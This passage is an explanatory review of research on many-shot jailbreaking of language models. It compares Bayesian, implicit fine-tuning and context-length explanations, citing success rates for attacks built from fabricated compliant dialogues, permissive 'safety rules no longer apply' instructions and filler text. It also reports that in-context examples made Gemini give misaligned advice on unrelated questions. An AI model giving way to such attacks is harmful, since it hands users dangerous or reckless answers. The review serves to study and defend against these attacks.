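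Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had messier effects. This method trains a model on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It changed the models' knowledge of all five tasks and even lowered the probability of correct examples of the favoured task. The more DPO the models had, the worse every law fitted them. In a second set of runs, where models of all sizes trained for the same number of steps, the fits after DPO failed, with errors in the tens of thousands or more, compared with below 0.1 for good fits. Developers use DPO and similar methods in safety training, so these results leave a serious gap in the case for explaining that training as a change of prior.

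The seven real models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team tested them on two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a new set of many-shot prompts based on HarmBench. For each combination of model and dataset, the team built 50 prompts that filled the context window, then discarded the last tenth of each because many models performed worse there.

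A final comparison used Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction training, which includes safety training. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower after instruction training, but with enough examples, the probability of the unsafe task rose close to its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction training changed how probable the harmful task was initially, but not how easily the model could learn it from examples. They suggest that developers may use too little computation for instruction training, compared with the original training, to have a larger effect.

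This result comes from a single pair of small models, and the conclusion depends on separating two causes that both delay the rise. A lower prior shifts the curve to the right without changing its steepness, whereas weaker evidence per shot also flattens it. The difference is easy to see on a clean curve, but on a noisy one the fit can attribute the effect of one cause to the other. The finding is also in some tension with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to evoke once it has appeared.

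### Several curves fit

Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with the two power laws of Anil and colleagues and with a logistic (S-shaped) curve plotted against the logarithm of n. They divided each fitted curve's typical error by the average of the measured probabilities, so an error of 0.05 is about 5% of the average. The middle columns show results for the synthetic tasks before any fine-tuning.

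| Law | Synthetic data, whole curve | Synthetic data, predicted from first 5% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

The four laws fit the whole curve almost equally well. The Bayesian law did better at extrapolation, when the laws were fitted to only the first 5% of the data and used to predict the rest. Extrapolation is the harder test, and the relevant one for predicting the effect of long prompts from that of short ones.

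The Bayesian law's lead depends on how it is simplified, though. The full law for five tasks has 31 parameters, so the team reduced the number by assuming that some of them are equal. The version in the table has an extrapolation error of 0.0493. The other natural way to simplify the law gives 0.0603, barely better than the plain power law, and the full law gives 0.1820, the worst of all. All three versions describe a Bayesian learner, so the result is as much evidence for keeping the number of parameters down as for Bayes' rule.

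On real models, all four laws had errors about six times as large as on the synthetic data, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. The logistic curve, which assumes nothing about how models learn, had the lowest average error, and its error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's. Arora and colleagues write in their abstract that the Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviours will return. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call the Bayesian interpretation compatible with the behaviour of real models and do not claim to have proved it.

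### Harmless tasks and an averaging head

If jailbreaking is ordinary task inference, harmless tasks should produce similar curves. Anil and colleagues tested this with six public datasets, including general-knowledge, common-sense and logic questions, on the model that Anthropic fine-tuned into Claude 2.0. The NLL of the correct answers also followed power laws. The team took this as some evidence of a shared mechanism, and concluded that a defence that stops a model learning from harmful examples might also make it worse at learning from useful ones.

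A shared curve is fairly weak evidence, because quite different processes can produce a power law. But the comparison shows that the curve is not specific to harmful content or to safety training, which the base model had not had.

Their toy model, in which success approaches its limit as 1/n, is one possible account of the shared mechanism. Its averaging component is a single attention head, which takes a weighted combination of information from earlier positions in the text. The head gives equal weight to the last token of every shot, and the resulting vector acts as a summary of the task.

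Anil and colleagues also describe a second way to get the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. As the number of shots n grows, that token's share of the total attention shrinks like 1/n, and the summary moves towards what the examples have in common. Suppose the start token attracts as much attention as 50 shots. The examples then supply a sixth of the summary after 10 shots, half after 50 and four-fifths after 200. This would explain, without assuming a low prior, why a few shots have little effect.

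A Bayesian learner adds up evidence, so its odds grow exponentially with the number of unanimous examples, and 100 are far more convincing than ten. An averaging head gains less from extra examples, because the average of 100 identical vectors is the same as the average of ten. More examples only make the average less noisy or reduce the start token's share of it, so the toy model levels off slowly.

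The measured slopes match neither very well. Anil and colleagues plot them without listing the exponents, but the graphs allow rough estimates. On harmful requests, Claude 2.0's NLL stayed between about 400 and 560 from one shot to 64, which implies an exponent below 0.1 if the floor is zero. On the personality questions, it fell by several powers of ten between two shots and 128, which implies an exponent well above 1. The toy model predicts exactly 1 in both cases. Wording probably accounts for much of the gap on harmful requests, but it can't explain the gap on the personality questions, which have one-word answers. The steep fall there is closer to what a Bayesian learner would produce, but a Bayesian learner's curve should keep getting steeper on logarithmic axes until it nears its limit, and the measured curves settled into straight lines.

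Arora and colleagues reject the toy model for another reason. It levels off only at large n, and they argue that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. But the plain power law's error on real models was only slightly higher than that of the other curves. The toy derivation is also an approximation for large n and makes no prediction about the first few shots, so a poor fit there does not count against it.

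### Is learning in context Bayesian at all?

A more direct test than the shape of the curve is whether a model's predictions obey rules that any Bayesian learner must obey. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one such rule, the martingale property. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives a 30% chance that the next exchange will be compliant, then draws that exchange at random from its own predictions and adds it to the record. Its next prediction may be higher or lower than 30%, but the average over many such draws must still be 30%, because a learner cannot gain information from its own guesses. The rule holds whenever the order of the examples carries no information.

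Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The researchers consider the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian falsified.

Earlier results also suggested this. In the two-task formula, the order of the shots cannot matter because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Yet when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, the accuracy of one of their small models varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. Unlike the simpler law of Arora and colleagues, the theory of Xie and colleagues allows for some effect of order, because it treats the prompt as continuous text in which the joins between examples affect the prediction.

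A model can break the martingale rule and still become more inclined to "answer everything" with each compliant example, which is all that the basic account of jailbreaking requires. The numerical predictions are less secure because they need stronger assumptions. For example, the claim that an attacker needs only 20 more shots to offset a millionfold cut in the prior holds only if every shot multiplies the odds by the same factor, and this may not be true of a learner that is only loosely Bayesian.

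Work from 2026 mostly finds loose agreement with Bayes' rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after successive rounds of argument from a prosecution or a defence. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct Bayesian values, but all the models deviated from them, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested a range of scenarios and came to a more negative conclusion, that language models generally violate the rule when they update in context. These studies bear on jailbreaking only indirectly, because they look at beliefs about matters described in the prompt, such as a defendant's guilt. A model might be poor at updating those beliefs but better at recognising what sort of dialogue it is in.

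*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) is more relevant because it follows models over many rounds. In games with hidden information, it compared each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule required. The two matched reasonably well at first, particularly when the researchers read the beliefs from the model's internal activations instead of its statements. As the game went on, they matched less well and the model's updates became smaller. If fabricated dialogue has the same effect, the hundredth exchange would change the model's beliefs less than the first.

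*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes this kind of discount in its theory. It treats examples as evidence about a concept. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations, is treated as a change in the prior. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the response to many-shot prompts followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−d), where N is the number of examples and d sets how quickly later ones lose weight. Steering moved the curve sideways, as the theory predicts for a change in the prior. The theory also predicted results at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit.

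The discount removes much of the contrast between the Bayesian law and the power law. When d is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of the number of shots. Overturning prior odds of one in a million then takes 20 doublings, or about 400 shots, and overturning odds of one in a trillion takes 40 doublings, or about 1,600 shots. The power law gave the same numbers with an exponent of 0.5. Safety training that lowers the prior would again multiply the length of a successful attack instead of adding a fixed number of shots.

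Such a discount can be rational. The plain law treats the shots as independent, but in most experiments a single model wrote all the example answers, and a hundred answers from one source are weaker evidence than a hundred from unrelated conversations. An ideal Bayesian learner that allowed for a common source would also give later shots less weight.

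## Second explanation: the examples act as temporary fine-tuning

The Bayesian account describes what a model infers from a prompt but not how the network computes it. A second explanation, which addresses the computation, is that a prompt full of examples of compliance affects the next answer much as further training on them would. Such training could undo the model's safety training. The prompt doesn't change the stored weights, so its effect ends with the conversation.

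Temporary fine-tuning would explain why eight shots do little and 200 do a lot, since training usually works through many small corrections. It would also explain why harmless tasks produce similar curves, since training improves a model at those too. And it would mean that an attacker needs enough examples but no clever wording.

### One training step inside an attention layer

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, measures the error on some examples, calculates how each weight affects that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer, small enough to work out by hand, can reproduce the result of one such step without changing any weights.

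Take a model that multiplies its input x by a single weight W, and examples that follow the rule y = 2x. With N examples, one step of gradient descent changes the weight by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose that W starts at 0, η is 0.2, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The change is 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. For a new input of 3, the model's answer therefore moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

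An attention layer can reach the same answer by grouping the same multiplications differently. It compares the new input with each example's input by multiplying them, which gives 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. It then multiplies each result by that example's answer, giving 3×2 = 6 and 6×4 = 24, and adds these to get 30. Scaling by η/N, which is 0.1, gives 3.

This works for linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the operation standard attention uses to turn the comparison scores into shares adding up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues first chose the layer's weights by hand, then trained similar layers on a stream of small regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained layers matched both the hand-built weights and the predictions of gradient descent. But the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

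Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that such results show what a network could do, not necessarily what language models actually do. The small networks were trained only on problems in the same format as the test, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, the hand-built construction would need some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, far sparser than the model's real matrices. When they compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, the two changed the model's output in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

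### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) did not need to assume linear attention. They studied the transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats many times. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

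Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a request x alone, A(C, x) its output when a context C comes first, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. Deleting the context and adding the following change to W leaves the MLP's output exactly as it was:

ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Single numbers can stand in for the vectors and the matrix. If W is 4, A(x) is 2 and A(C, x) is 3, the context raises the product from 8 to 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4×1×2/4 = 2, so the new weight is 6, and without the context it also gives 6×2 = 12.

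The update has rank one, meaning the whole matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it changes the layer's response along only one direction of its input. Blocks in real models also carry information past the MLP, so they need a second correction, to a bias term. With both corrections, the two computations agreed to within about a millionth in a ten-layer network that the team had trained on regression.

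The result is exact because it rests on few assumptions. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. A shopping list placed before a request also has a corresponding rank-one update. Many other updates would produce the same output, and the formula gives the smallest. The update also depends on x, so every request gets a different one, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests.

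Each token added to the context produces another implicit weight update, and Dherin and colleagues write the sequence of updates as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because a suitable choice of loss (the quantity that training reduces) turns any sequence of weight changes into gradient descent. To test whether that loss is related to the task, they fine-tuned the MLP weights of a small transformer on the same regression examples that they put in its context. Fine-tuning and the implicit updates reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions.

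That supports the fine-tuning view, but only for regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory but left the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

### The argument applied to many-shot jailbreaking

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies these ideas to harmful examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request shifts as more shots are added, and they interpret the shift as implicit fine-tuning on harmful data.

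Their argument begins with the training that an attacker could carry out with access to the weights:

θ_harm = θ₀ − α · Σ ∇Lᵢ

Here θ₀ stands for the safety-trained weights, α for the learning rate, and Lᵢ for the negative log-likelihood of the i-th harmful answer. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇Lᵢ raises Lᵢ fastest, so subtracting the gradient makes that answer more likely.

An attacker without this access puts the same N examples in the prompt. For this case, Chen and colleagues take an equation from *Learning without training* that moves the prompt into the weights one token at a time:

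Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + (Wᵢ₋₁·ΔA(cᵢ))·aᵢᵀ / ‖aᵢ‖²

Here cᵢ is the i-th token, ΔA(cᵢ) is the change it makes to the attention output, and aᵢ is the attention output from the remaining tokens and the request. This is the rank-one formula applied repeatedly.

The last equation concerns the model's activations for the harmful request, Z(x). Chen and colleagues consider one training step on the average of the harmful examples. They then make a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change that is proportional to the size of the step:

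ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

The factor ∇Z(x) describes how the activations respond to small changes in the weights. The equation therefore gives the direction in which harmful fine-tuning would push the activations. The paper concludes that a model under attack is "structurally isomorphic" to one fine-tuned on the harmful examples.

The equations do not establish that the prompt has the same effect as a training step. The token equation contains attention outputs but no loss, and it would hold just as well for a prompt full of refusals. The activation equation assumes a training step on the harmful answers and describes its effect, but the paper never derives that step from the token equation.

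A direct test would fine-tune a model on the harmful examples and check whether the request's representation moves in the same direction as it does when those examples are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. They acknowledge that their approximation leaves out some details of model architecture and how developers train particular models for safety.

They also cite *COLD-Steer* (2026), a method that estimates how training on a few examples would change a model's activations, then makes that change while the model runs. It steers behaviour well, even though it relies on what the paper describes as a simple approximation. This shows that training-like shifts in activations can change what a model does, but not that examples in a prompt cause such shifts.

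### Growth with the number of shots

Chen and colleagues set out to explain why more examples make the attack stronger, but their activation equation does not predict this. It divides by N, so 256 similar examples shift the request no further than one does. Their equation for explicit fine-tuning does not divide by N. The two match only if α equals η/N, so the learning rate would have to shrink as the prompt grew.

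Shen and colleagues had already criticised the same factor in the hand-built attention layer. The layer's weights contain η/N, although N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt. With no examples, the factor becomes infinite. In the regression example, giving both examples twice leaves the answer at 3 if the factor adjusts to the new N. If the factor stays at 0.1, the answer doubles to 6, which happens to be correct, but giving them four times produces 12.

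Dropping the division restores the growth but conflicts with the assumption that the step is small. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is 0 when it refuses and 1 when it complies, and that each harmful training example moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance towards 1. The table compares this training with two first-order estimates of it.

| Shots | Estimate from the average | Estimate from the sum | Training on one example after another |
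|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.92 |

The average does not grow as examples are added. The sum is accurate for eight shots, but at 256 it goes far beyond full compliance. The paper's error term contains the square of a sum over all N examples, so the error can grow as N². The approximation is therefore more trustworthy for short prompts than for the long ones used in many-shot jailbreaking.

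The effect of training on one example after another grows with each shot and then levels off, which is the pattern an explanation of the attack should produce. The token equation also works in successive steps, so it may be a better starting point than the activation equation. In the regression experiments of Dherin and colleagues, each addition to the context changed the implicit weights less than the one before, and the changes approached zero. Alternatively, η itself may grow with the prompt because the examples take a larger share of the model's attention, as in the start-token mechanism that Anil and colleagues describe.

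None of this yet explains the measured power law. In the one-weight model, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. A mixture of many exponential processes with different speeds can look like a power law over a limited range, so the measured curves do not rule out a training-like process. But Chen and colleagues do not derive a curve to compare with them.

### The order of the examples

The Bayesian and fine-tuning explanations share the basic predictions that more compliant examples make compliance more likely, refusals among the examples make it less likely, and the effect ends when the context does.

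The two explanations may describe the same process. Dherin and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues showing that transformers can emulate ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line while keeping its coefficients small. If the errors and coefficients are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, ridge regression gives the same estimate as Bayes' rule. A network could therefore reach a Bayesian answer by a computation that resembles training.

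The order of the examples may not separate the two explanations, because gradient descent on a whole batch averages the examples and so ignores their order, as the simplest Bayesian learner does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) mentions this insensitivity to order as a discrepancy with in-context learning. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders and found that order affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

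Training on one example at a time does depend on order. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway to a target, which is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. A compliant example followed by a refusal leaves the weight at 0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.5, because the later example counts for more.

Chen and colleagues similarly found that adding a single refusal to a many-shot prompt reduced harmful answers more when the refusal was in the middle of the harmful examples than when it was at the start. But a Bayesian learner would also give recent examples more weight if it allowed for a change of speaker partway through the text. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out the simplest version of each explanation but does not distinguish between the two explanations.

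### Misbehaviour beyond the subject of the examples

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security vulnerabilities. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If examples in a prompt act like training data, a few bad examples on one subject should also lead to harmful answers on others.

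Afonin and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what triggers it. They showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. Over ten different sets of examples, another model classified 30.6% of the answers as misaligned. When the examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports instead, the figure was 32.3%.

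The rates were almost as high, at 28.6% and 31.4%, on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. For example, when asked about isolation after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found similar rates in a sample.

The harmful answers had almost no effect unless the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue. When it presented the same answers as excerpts from documents, the rates fell to 0.6% for finance and 0.8% for sports. In a separate test with financial advice, question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples produced no misaligned answers.

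The Bayesian explanation easily accounts for the difference between dialogue and documents, because an assistant's reckless answers are evidence about that assistant, whereas a quotation from someone else is not. But the effect of real fine-tuning also depends on framing. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the training data presented the code as educational. The difference is therefore compatible with both explanations.

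The effect of adding examples fits both explanations less well. For financial advice, the difference between dialogue and documents was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, where Gemini refused more often. Simple versions of both explanations predict the opposite. Perhaps the model more easily recognises a long run of reckless advice as something to refuse, but Liu and colleagues do not establish the cause. Eight examples can worsen one model's answers to unrelated questions, but the same number hardly affected Claude 2.0's answers to harmful requests, so spillover and many-shot jailbreaking may be different processes.

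The effect also varies widely between models. It was smaller in xAI's Grok 4.1 and absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. The rank-one rewriting applies to all of these models if they use standard transformer blocks, so it cannot explain why the examples change Gemini's behaviour but not Claude's.

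## Third explanation: length itself weakens safety behaviour

The first two explanations attribute the effect to the content of the examples. A third explanation is that a long prompt weakens safety behaviour regardless of its content, and that harmful dialogue is just one way of filling the context window. If length alone explained the effect, an attacker would need no harmful examples, and a filter that searches prompts for them would miss attacks that used other text.

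Kim, Lee and colleagues make the strongest case for such a length effect in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They tested six main models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt held an instruction, then a stretch of examples or other text, then one of 50 clearly harmful requests. To select these requests, they discarded any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered under an ordinary instruction to be helpful. They ran each test with five random orderings of the examples and used GPT-4o as the judge.

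Most of the experiments, however, replaced the ordinary instruction with a permissive one that told the model its safety rules no longer applied.

### Many short examples or a few long ones

To separate the effect of the number of shots from that of prompt length, the team built three sets of harmful exchanges. Each set filled 128,000 tokens, but one had 128 long exchanges, another 512 of medium length, and the third 2,048 short ones. The table gives approximate lengths and the success rates, in percent, under the permissive instruction.

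| Shots | Tokens per shot | Total tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| 512 | 250 | 128,000 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 128,000 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| 128 | 250 | 32,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 128 | 64 | 8,000 | 2.0 | 68.0 |

With 128 exchanges, the attack on Qwen 2.5 7B almost always worked if the exchanges filled the context window and almost never worked if they didn't. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the number of exchanges.

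Llama 3.1 70B fits that conclusion less well. It complied 68% of the time after 128 short exchanges, which took up about 8,000 tokens, but only 2% of the time after 32 medium exchanges of the same total length. So length predicts the attack's success near the limit of the context window, but for this model it predicts rather little at shorter lengths.

### Essays and placeholder text

The more surprising experiments replaced the harmful exchanges with something else. The replacements included ordinary questions and answers from a public training collection, essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. In some tests the team repeated a single exchange until it filled the prompt. The permissive instruction stayed in place throughout. These are the success rates, in percent, at about 128,000 tokens:

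| Text before the request | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful exchanges | 84.8 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 79.1 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 33.1 | 70.8 | 2.0 |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 84.5 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Mock-Latin exchanges | 76.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Essays | 14.7 | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| Mock-Latin prose | 95.3 | 18.4 | 5.2 |

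Llama 3.1 70B complied with more harmful requests after pages of mock Latin than after hundreds of answers to harmful questions. The gap could be even wider with shorter prompts. The model complied with 91% of requests after about 8,000 tokens of essays, and with 2% after the same length of harmful exchanges. Llama 3.1 8B rarely complied at full length, but it complied with 44% of requests after 8,000 tokens of essays. Its rate never exceeded 10% after varied harmful exchanges of medium length.

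Clearly, then, a long prompt can make a model comply without containing a single example of compliance with a harmful request. Neither the Bayesian explanation nor the fine-tuning one predicts that in its simple form. (A defender of either could reply that harmless exchanges still show an assistant answering every question. That doesn't help with the essays.)

But the same table is evidence against the claim that content hardly matters. All seven texts are about the same length, so if length were the only cause, attacks on a given model would succeed about equally often with each text. Instead, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B ranges from 15% to 95%. Essays were the weakest filler for that model but one of the stronger ones for Qwen 2.5 7B.

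### Weakness, decline and rebound

As the prompts grew, success rates under the permissive instruction often peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. Llama 3.1 70B complied 3% of the time with no examples, 49% with two medium-length exchanges, and never with 16. Its rate was only 4% with 256 exchanges, but 85% with 512. When prose replaced the exchanges, the first peak usually came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The second rise was far from universal. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered none of the requests after 512 harmful exchanges.

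A steady power law cannot produce the decline, and the final jump is also too steep for one. If the success rates were the probabilities of a one-word answer, the NLL would fall from 3.2 to 0.16 between 256 and 512 shots. Fitting that fall would take an exponent above 4, yet the success rate did not change over the previous doubling.

This doesn't refute the power law in NLL itself. Kim and colleagues also measured NLL on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it fell consistently as the number of shots grew, while the success rate stayed close to zero across most of the range.

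### What the instruction contributes

The team also ran the medium-length harmful exchanges with both the ordinary instruction and an openly malicious one. These runs change how the phases look.

Under the ordinary instruction and with up to 64 exchanges, none of the six models complied more than 2% of the time. Low rates with no examples were expected, because the team had picked requests that models refuse under this instruction. At 512 exchanges, Qwen 2.5 7B complied 92% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 78%. The other four models complied 22%, 4%, 0% and 0% of the time.

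The order was nearly reversed under the malicious instruction. With no examples, Qwen 2.5 7B complied 97% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 87%. Adding harmful exchanges lowered compliance to 0% and 2% respectively at 64 exchanges, but it rose again to 97% and 78% at 512.

So the early weakness seems to come from the instruction, and the decline may occur partly because the instruction has less effect as more text separates it from the request. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that a long run of harmful exchanges makes a model more likely to refuse. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, and the 70B model was far more compliant at 8,000 tokens with essays, which wouldn't trigger such training.

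The rebound, by contrast, occurred in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B whatever the instruction was. That makes it the best evidence for a length effect, though it may instead reflect poor replies being counted as successful attacks. The Qwen models relied on YaRN, a technique for extending a context window, and any model may write poor replies close to its context limit. The judge had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a rambling reply that never refused could count as a success. GPT-4o's 96% accuracy as a judge was measured on 500 question-and-answer samples from existing datasets, so it is weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4o judges replies to prompts of 128,000 tokens.

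A larger gap in the evidence is that the tests with harmless or meaningless text all used the permissive instruction. They show that such text can strengthen the effect of an instruction that already invites misconduct. For length alone to be the explanation, 128,000 tokens of essays would also have to overcome the safety behaviour of a model told merely to be helpful, which these tests didn't examine.

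### The conflict over topics

In the topic experiment by Anil and colleagues, examples about discrimination alone failed on requests about deception, but a mixture of subjects other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception. If length alone explained the attack, the subject of the examples should make little difference. The team tested mixed subjects because an attacker who wants dangerous knowledge may not have any of it to put in the examples, so the attack is more worrying if it transfers between subjects. In all four categories, success with varied examples from other subjects kept rising as the researchers added shots. The group that repeated the attack on HarmBench also found that variety mattered.

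Kim and colleagues, however, found that a mixed set of harmful exchanges had no consistent advantage over sets limited to one topic, such as crime or privacy. They suggest that the source of the examples could explain the disagreement. Theirs came mostly from public datasets, while a model without safety training wrote the ones used on Claude 2.0. If the attack depends on harmful material that the model hasn't seen before, public examples might be too familiar to work.

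The permissive instruction is at least as likely to be the cause. In the experiment on Claude 2.0, only the examples could convey that the assistant would answer anything, whereas an instruction that suspends every rule establishes this before the examples begin. The requests also differed. The 50 requests covered more than one category, so a single-topic set of examples could match some of them, whereas the failed test on Claude 2.0 ruled out any match.

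Topic did matter in Kim and colleagues' detailed results, but not consistently. At about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B complied with every request after exchanges about privacy and with 6% after the mixed set. Near the maximum length, Llama 3.1 70B complied 43% of the time after exchanges about discrimination, and between 78% and 100% of the time after each of the five other topics. Discrimination also produced the lowest compliance in Qwen 2.5 14B, at 32% compared with at least 57% for the other topics, but not in Qwen 2.5 7B.

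The same subject may have failed on Claude 2.0 by coincidence. But in the sample exchanges that Anil and colleagues print, the answer about discrimination argues for a prejudice in continuous prose, while the other three give numbered instructions. Learning from an example to voice a prejudice is rather different from learning to explain how to commit a crime. A set of examples can therefore be narrow in the kind of answer as well as in the subject, and neither should make a difference if only length matters.

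Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. Harmful exchanges made this version more compliant and harmless ones had little effect, as the other two explanations predict. Instruction training reversed this pattern, making the model more resistant to harmful exchanges and less resistant to harmless ones.

The paper attributes the vulnerability to limitations inherent in the models' architecture. But instruction training does not change the architecture, so at least in this model, the vulnerability to harmless text seems to come from training or from a gap in it.

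### Refusals after neutral text

A cleaner test for a length effect leaves out examples and permissive instructions and counts refusals as neutral text accumulates. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, ran such a test on agents that call software tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

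With random tokens after the task, four models from 2025 behaved in four ways:

- OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano refused more, from about 5% of harmful tasks without padding to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens.
- xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused less. It started at about 80%, and the paper gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in one place and as half the starting rate in another.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens, then abruptly more as it neared its maximum length.
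- OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

Changes in refusal rates don't clearly show changes in safety, because the models also got worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so by then it was hardly capable of completing a harmful one. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The confusion that makes a model fail at tasks may also make it refuse them.

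Other measurements are just as mixed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with up to 49% of requests after a short stretch of essays but with under 1% after the longest, even under the permissive instruction. In *LongSafety*, which used text related to the request instead of neutral text, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the text grew longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, which suggests that for them the presence of related text mattered more than its length.

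The effect of length also depends on where the padding is placed. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when padding came before the task than when it came after. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), which hides harmful requests in long harmless documents, found that these attacks were less effective when the request came at the end. The request always comes last in many-shot jailbreaking, so any effect of length on how the model handles the request should be near its weakest.

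In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) inserted text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, between a safety instruction and a jailbreak prompt, and tested the result on Qwen3.5-4B. With little text in between, the instruction protected the model well. Its benefit shrank as the gap grew, and eventually the model resisted the attack less well than it did with the same padding and no instruction. Defences that acted on the model's internal computation at every token kept working at all the lengths tested. This suggests that neutral text mainly weakens the influence of whatever is at the start of the prompt, but leaves open how much it weakens refusals that come from training.

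### Why length might matter

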